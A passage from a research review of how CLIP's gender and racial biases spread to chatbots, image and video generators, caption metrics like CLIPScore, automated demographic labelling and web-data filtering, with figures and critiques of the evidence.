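| 0.4 | 0.162 | 99.0% | 0.53 | 1,496 |
| 0.6 | 0.142 | 97.5% | 0.50 | 1,454 |
| 0.8 | 0.117 | 88.6% | 0.48 | 1,360 |
| 1 | 0.106 | 59.1% | 0.41 | 1,152 |

At a strength of 0.6, which the researchers recommend, LLaVA's bias score fell by a fifth with no loss of general ability, but the share of occupations with a significant gender difference fell only from 35% to 32.5%. At full strength, the bias score fell by a third, but general ability dropped by 20% and CLIP could no longer reliably recognise ten easy kinds of object.

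A control experiment on CLIP raises doubts about the cause. When the team switched off random neurons instead of the gender ones, gender skew at 0.6 was 0.141, against 0.139 with the gender neurons off. Nearly all of the drop therefore seems to come from passing the embedding through the autoencoder, which loses some detail, rather than from switching off the gender neurons. The age and race neurons did have an effect of their own. Age skew was 0.832 with the age neurons off and 0.958 with random neurons off. A random-neuron control on LLaVA-1.5 would show whether its lower gender-bias score has the same explanation.

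Whatever role the neurons play, this is evidence that LLaVA's gender differences depend on the image encoder's output, because nothing else in the system changed. But the stereotype may not be in the encoder. A chatbot can treat pictures of men and women differently only if its encoder passes on some information about gender. That information might be accurate, and the language model might add the stereotype that men work better under pressure. Reducing the information would then lower the bias score even though the stereotype came from the language model.

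The findings of An and colleagues are compatible with the weak correlations in the ten-model study, because an encoder can be necessary for a chatbot's bias even if the encoder's association scores do not predict how biased the chatbot will be. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare encoders that recognise gender equally well but differ in how strongly they associate it with occupations.

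### A text encoder steering an image generator

Stable Diffusion's output is biased. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations and labelled them automatically. 99% of the generated software developers appeared White, while 56% of software developers in the United States are White. All the generated flight attendants appeared female, though women are only a slight majority of real flight attendants. These figures measure bias in the whole system, so they don't isolate how much of it comes from CLIP's text network.

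The generator starts with random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, a large network predicts the noise in the current picture $z_t$, once with the prompt's embedding *c* and once with an empty prompt. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

The weight *w* is normally greater than one, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. CLIP's image network is not used here, unlike in the VQGAN test on American identity, where CLIP scored the pictures.

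If the embedding of "a nurse" leans towards "a female nurse", the prompt will push every step of image generation towards a woman. But the generator could learn the stereotype even if the embedding didn't lean that way. It trains on captioned pictures, so it needs only an embedding that distinguishes "nurse" from other words to learn that most pictures of nurses show women. The gender balance in LAION-400M predicts Stable Diffusion's output fairly well, but that would be true whether the stereotype came from the embedding or from the generator's own training.

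Several studies attribute bias in generated pictures to the text encoder, with varying support. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) names CLIP as a source of the difference between the bias in the generator's training data and the bias in its output. But its experiment compared pictures with pictures, which tests CLIP's image encoder, and Stable Diffusion doesn't use that encoder. *LightFair* (2025) tested the text encoder more directly by measuring, for 80 occupations, how much closer the prompt's embedding was to pictures of one gender than to pictures of the other. The larger this difference, the more uneven the gender split in the generated pictures tended to be. However, the text encoder and the generator both learned from web captions, so they could share a bias without one having passed it to the other.

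*LightFair* also reports that the noise-prediction network amplifies the text encoder's bias. For six occupations, the gender difference was larger in the embeddings of generated pictures than in the embeddings of prompts. The two differences are hard to compare because similarities between pictures and similarities between texts can have different ranges.

The most useful evidence comes from replacing only the generator's text encoder. *SANER* (2024) did this in Stable Diffusion, using a version of CLIP's text encoder trained to remove gender from neutral descriptions. The gender-bias score, averaged over occupations, fell from 0.51 to 0.39, and the generator still produced a woman or a man whenever the prompt specified one. An older projection method lowered the score only to 0.47, and the generator then produced a woman in just 58% of the cases where the prompt specified one.

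On this measure, changing the text encoder removed about a quarter of the bias. The rest may not all come from the generator, because the new embeddings may still have contained some gender information. A quarter is also not the text encoder's exact share, because the generator was trained with the original embeddings and might behave differently if trained with the new ones.

*FAIRT2V* (2026) found that CLIP's embeddings of 16 occupations form clusters related to gender. It calls the text pathway the primary source of bias in video generators, partly because the people in the generated videos always matched the gender in the prompt when there was one. That shows the text can override the generator's tendencies, but not where those tendencies come from when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

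In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate many pictures from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", then trained simple classifiers to predict each pictured person's gender from the network's internal activity. The predictions were most accurate in the self-attention layers, where parts of the picture influence one another, and less accurate in the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters.

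The researchers then altered two to four self-attention layers and left the text encoder unchanged. Their measure of gender imbalance fell from 0.564 to 0.087, roughly the same as going from 90% of one gender to 56%. Racial imbalance fell less, from 0.558 to 0.266.

This result is useful for anyone who wants balanced pictures, but it does not rule out the text encoder as a source of bias. Every picture made from the same prompt has the same text embedding, so the embedding cannot explain why one picture shows a man and the next a woman, but it can still affect how many of each appear. The classifiers locate the layers where the network determines the gender of a single picture. They do not identify what makes men more common overall. A strong enough adjustment to those layers could also cancel a bias that came from the text.

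CLIP's influence on image generators is shrinking as developers adopt other text encoders. Several newer generators use a full language model to interpret the prompt. FLUX.1-dev uses CLIP ViT-L/14 together with T5, a text-only model. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) steers the gender and race of the people in FLUX.1-dev's pictures by altering only the CLIP embedding.

Removing CLIP does not remove the bias. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compares eight generators on 1,024 prompts, with ten pictures per prompt. The four that used language models, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, produced more skewed pictures on average than the four with older text encoders, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The generators also differ in training data and design, so the comparison does not show that switching to a language model caused the extra skew. But Park and colleagues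 traced part of the bias to the standing instructions that tell the language model how to interpret prompts. Removing those instructions weakened the association between the embeddings of neutral prompts and gender.

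## When CLIP itself is the judge or the filter

CLIP's bias can affect systems that don't contain CLIP. Researchers use CLIP to count men and women in generated pictures, developers use it to score captions, and dataset builders use it to choose which web pictures to keep for training. People who rely on these counts, scores and datasets may not know that CLIP was used to produce them.

### Counting people in generated pictures

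Measuring bias in an image generator requires labeling hundreds or thousands of pictures, which CLIP can do cheaply. In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) checked how far CLIP's labels can be trusted. EquiSteer is a method for making generators produce a more even mix of people. The team first evaluated the method with zero-shot labels from CLIP ViT-L/14, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that accepts pictures, label the same images. For each generator and attribute, they used about 1,600 pictures of people in eight occupations, half of them made with EquiSteer.

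For gender, CLIP agreed with GPT-4o on 98.4% of the pictures from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, and on 99.7% of those from another generator, SANA. For race, with five groups to choose from, agreement was only 59.5% for SDXL and 45.7% for SANA. Of the people GPT-4o labelled White, CLIP gave the same label to 26% of those from SDXL and 5% of those from SANA. It often labelled the rest Latino or Asian. The likely cause is the weakness of the label "White" found in the markedness tests.

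The team measured racial imbalance as the average distance from equal shares:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c}\left|\,r_c - 0.2\,\right|$$

where $r_c$ is the share of pictures labelled as group *c*. The measure is 0 when all five groups are equally common and 0.32 when every picture shows the same group.

This number falls when CLIP fails to recognise White people as White. The first row of the table gives the average of two human annotators' labels for 50 ordinary SDXL pictures. The second row shows the result if CLIP recognised 26% of the White people, mislabelled the rest as Latino or Asian in equal numbers, and labelled everyone else correctly.

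| | White | Latino | Asian | Indian | Black | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 68% | 18% | 3% | 8% | 3% | 0.192 |
| With CLIP's errors | 18% | 43% | 28% | 8% | 3% | 0.124 |

Both rows describe the same pictures, but CLIP's errors make them look more varied and make Latino people appear to be the largest group. On the full set of ordinary SDXL pictures, the imbalance was 0.243 by GPT-4o's labels and 0.145 by CLIP's, so CLIP made the generator look much fairer than it was.

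The same errors made EquiSteer look less effective. With EquiSteer, SDXL's imbalance was 0.095 by CLIP's labels, a 35% reduction, and 0.085 by GPT-4o's, a 65% reduction. CLIP's labels are least reliable for generators that produce mostly White people, which are the most important ones to catch in an audit.

GPT-4o's labels are also fallible. The two annotators agreed on race for only about 80% of the pictures. GPT-4o matched one of them about 95% of the time and the other 83% to 86%, so its labels are closer to one person's judgement than to a consensus. The team also left out the pictures that GPT-4o marked as uncertain, about a fifth of those in the race comparison. Because the people are artificial, nobody can ask them how they identify. Still, CLIP agreed with each annotator on only 48% to 55% of the pictures, far below the annotators' agreement with each other.

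CLIP was inaccurate on glasses as well as race. It missed about half of the people wearing glasses in the SDXL pictures, while BLIP found 97% of them. High accuracy on gender therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy on other attributes.

### Comparing videos with videos

A researcher can avoid the word "White" by comparing generated pictures with other pictures. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* did this for videos from OpenAI's Sora. The researchers generated 30 videos for each of 17 occupations and seven academic awards, and averaged CLIP's image embeddings over 20 frames of each video. They tested whether the videos for each occupation or award were closer to videos of men or women, and to videos of White or Black Americans. Human annotators separately counted the men and the White people in each set. Where the CLIP-based effect was significant, its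 direction matched the human counts.

The size of the effects was less reliable. Annotators saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos for each of doctors, engineers and software developers, but the gender effects for these jobs were small to medium. For doctors, the effect size was −0.04, which shows no lean towards men. The researchers attribute this to details that come with the job, such as work clothes. When they instead compared the doctors with videos of "male doctors" and "female doctors", the effect rose above 0.8.

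This makes the paper's debiasing results harder to interpret. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid stereotypes, the race effects for janitors and postal workers changed from leaning White to leaning Black. But if a set with more than 27 men in 30 can score about zero, zero doesn't mean an even split. The scores show which way the videos changed, but the researchers would have to count the people in them to know whether most were now Black.

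### Scoring captions

Older scores for captions, such as CIDEr, measure how many words and phrases a caption shares with captions that people wrote for the same picture. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed a score that needs no human captions. It uses only the CLIP embeddings of the picture, *v*, and the caption, *c*:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v) = 2.5\,\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

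Similarities usually fall between about 0 and 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to about 0 to 1. On one set of photographs, the score's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr.

Anything that raises the cosine similarity, including a stereotype, also raises the score. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, tested this on 92,049 pictures covering 88 occupations, 52 activities and 39 objects. Each picture had two captions that differed only in gender, such as "a woman who is a dentist" and "a man who is a dentist". In one example, the wrong caption scored 0.75 and the right one 0.72, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.012 in cosine similarity.

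For each occupation, activity and object, the team counted separately for men and women how often the right caption scored higher. Accuracy differed significantly by gender for 54.9% of these concepts. CLIPScore was more accurate for women among makeup artists and people with necklaces, and for men among miners and people with basketballs. In these cases, it made more mistakes about people who didn't fit the stereotype. But the 54.9% includes every significant gap, whatever its size or direction, so it is not the share of concepts with a stereotype.

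The team then tested whether CLIPScore separates biased captions from corrected ones. They took captions from a model called FIBER, which gave the wrong gender for 6.3% of the pictures, and corrected the gender words in a second version. Both versions had an average CLIPScore of 66.2 out of 100. The original captions scored higher in 53.7% of cases overall, but for pictures of people with objects, the corrected ones scored higher in 60.3%. The larger problem is that correcting the errors hardly changes the score. On COCO, the corrections raised CIDEr from 132.2 to 147.0, while CLIPScore went from 76.3 to 76.2.

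Developers can also train a captioning model with CLIPScore as the reward. When Qiu and colleagues did this with FIBER, its gender errors rose from 6.3% to 6.8% on their own pictures. They did not test another reward on those pictures, so part of the rise may come from the extra training itself. On COCO, they tested two rewards, and errors rose from 1.4% to 1.6% with CLIPScore but fell to 1.2% with CIDEr. These differences are small, and the confidence intervals for 1.4% and 1.6% overlap. The experiment gives modest evidence that a biased score can add errors to a model trained on it.

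Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore removed every significant gender gap in the test with paired captions. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the reference captions stated the right gender and CIDEr rewards words that match the references. The combined score also loses CLIPScore's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need human captions.

Later studies also found CLIPScore insensitive to large changes. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) varied the examples that six models received before writing captions. The gender bias of the captions shifted substantially, but average CLIPScores, which lay between 25 and 35, varied by at most 0.67. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested how image generators depict different countries. Over a series of edits, human ratings of the pictures fell by an average of 44%, while CLIPScore rose slightly. This second result concerns picture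 quality and culture, so it is not evidence about gender.

### Choosing training data

Much of the text attached to web pictures does not describe them. Makers of large training sets therefore use OpenAI's CLIP to compare each picture with its text, and keep the pair only if

$$\cos(\text{picture},\,\text{text}) \geq t$$

The threshold *t* was 0.3 for LAION-400M. The standard CLIP filter in *DataComp* keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.243 with ViT-L/14. OpenCLIP models trained on these sets therefore learned from data selected using OpenAI's CLIP. If one of them shows the same bias as OpenAI's CLIP, the two results are not independent evidence about the web.

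Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from *DataComp* and examined what it removed. The data had no labels for the people shown, so the team ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample of 100,000 pictures. The software found a single face in about 11,000 of them and estimated gender and age. The team also labelled gender and race by matching each face's CLIP embedding to the most similar portraits in the Chicago Face Database. On held-out portraits, this method got race right 90.6% of the time, but only 65% of the time for Latina women.

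| Picture-text pairs | Excluded by the filter |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 70% |
| One face, labelled male | 72% |
| One face, labelled female | 75% |
| One face, labelled Black man | 65% |
| One face, labelled Black woman | 71% |
| English text | 52% |
| Text containing "woman" or "women" | 39% |

The gender and race figures in the table come from the portrait-matching method. By Amazon's labels, pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42% before filtering and by 64% after, so the share of women fell from about 41% to 38%. The filter kept girls more often than boys, but among people over 20 it kept men more often than women.

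Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger share of groups that were already rarer. The term fits their results for race less well. The filter excluded Asian people most often, followed by White, Latino and Black people, although White people made up two-thirds of the labelled faces.

The filter also passed text containing "career," "technology" or "person" more often when the text included words for men, and text containing "queen" more often when it included words for women. The result for "person" fits the limited evidence for a male default in CLIP.

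These differences do not show that a person's race or gender caused the exclusion. Pictures of Asian people may fail more often because more of them have captions in other languages, and CLIP learned mainly from English text. Websites also differ in how carefully they describe pictures, and stock-photo sites had especially high pass rates. The race comparison has a further problem because CLIP supplied both the labels and the filter. Whatever the cause, the filtered dataset has a different mix of people from the original.

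### Does the filter pass bias to the next model?

A filtered dataset could pass on bias in two ways. If it contains fewer pictures of a group, the next model may recognise that group less well. And if image-text pairs that fit CLIP's stereotypes pass the filter more often, those stereotypes will be more common in the next model's training data than on the web.

Suppose the web contained 100 pictures of male nurses and 100 of female nurses, all captioned "a nurse". CLIP's similarity scores between the pictures and the caption are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.03 and an average of 0.23 for the men and 0.24 for the women. A filter that kept only pictures scoring above 0.243 would keep about 33 of the men and 46 of the women, so 58% of the remaining pictures would show women. If developers trained a model on the filtered data and used it as their next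 filter, the imbalance could grow again.

Hong and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered data, so they did not test whether this happens. A comparison of 131 encoders by Ghate and colleagues offers indirect evidence. Compared with training on CC12M, a set of 12 million pairs, association effect sizes were an estimated 0.61 higher for DFN, a dataset selected by neural networks built for filtering, and 0.36 higher for DataComp. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for better performance tends to increase bias.

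Their figures are only weak evidence that the CLIP filter is to blame. The difference was 0.33 for LAION, which CLIP had filtered, and 0.35 for OpenAI's original data, which CLIP cannot have filtered because CLIP did not yet exist. CC12M is also an unusual baseline, since its makers replaced people's names with a placeholder. The effect sizes again include the tests on flowers and weapons, which do not measure social bias.

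*No Filter* (2024) provides more direct evidence that filtering can harm some groups, though it tested a language filter. Encoders trained only on pairs with English text classified pictures from non-Western and low-income communities less accurately than encoders trained on worldwide data. The study did not measure whether filtering strengthens stereotypes. Researchers could test this for CLIP filtering by training one encoder on a normally filtered dataset and another on a dataset of the same size in which the filter keeps an equal share of each group's pictures for each occupation. If filtering passes on a stereotype about an occupation, the first encoder should associate that occupation with one group more strongly than the second does.
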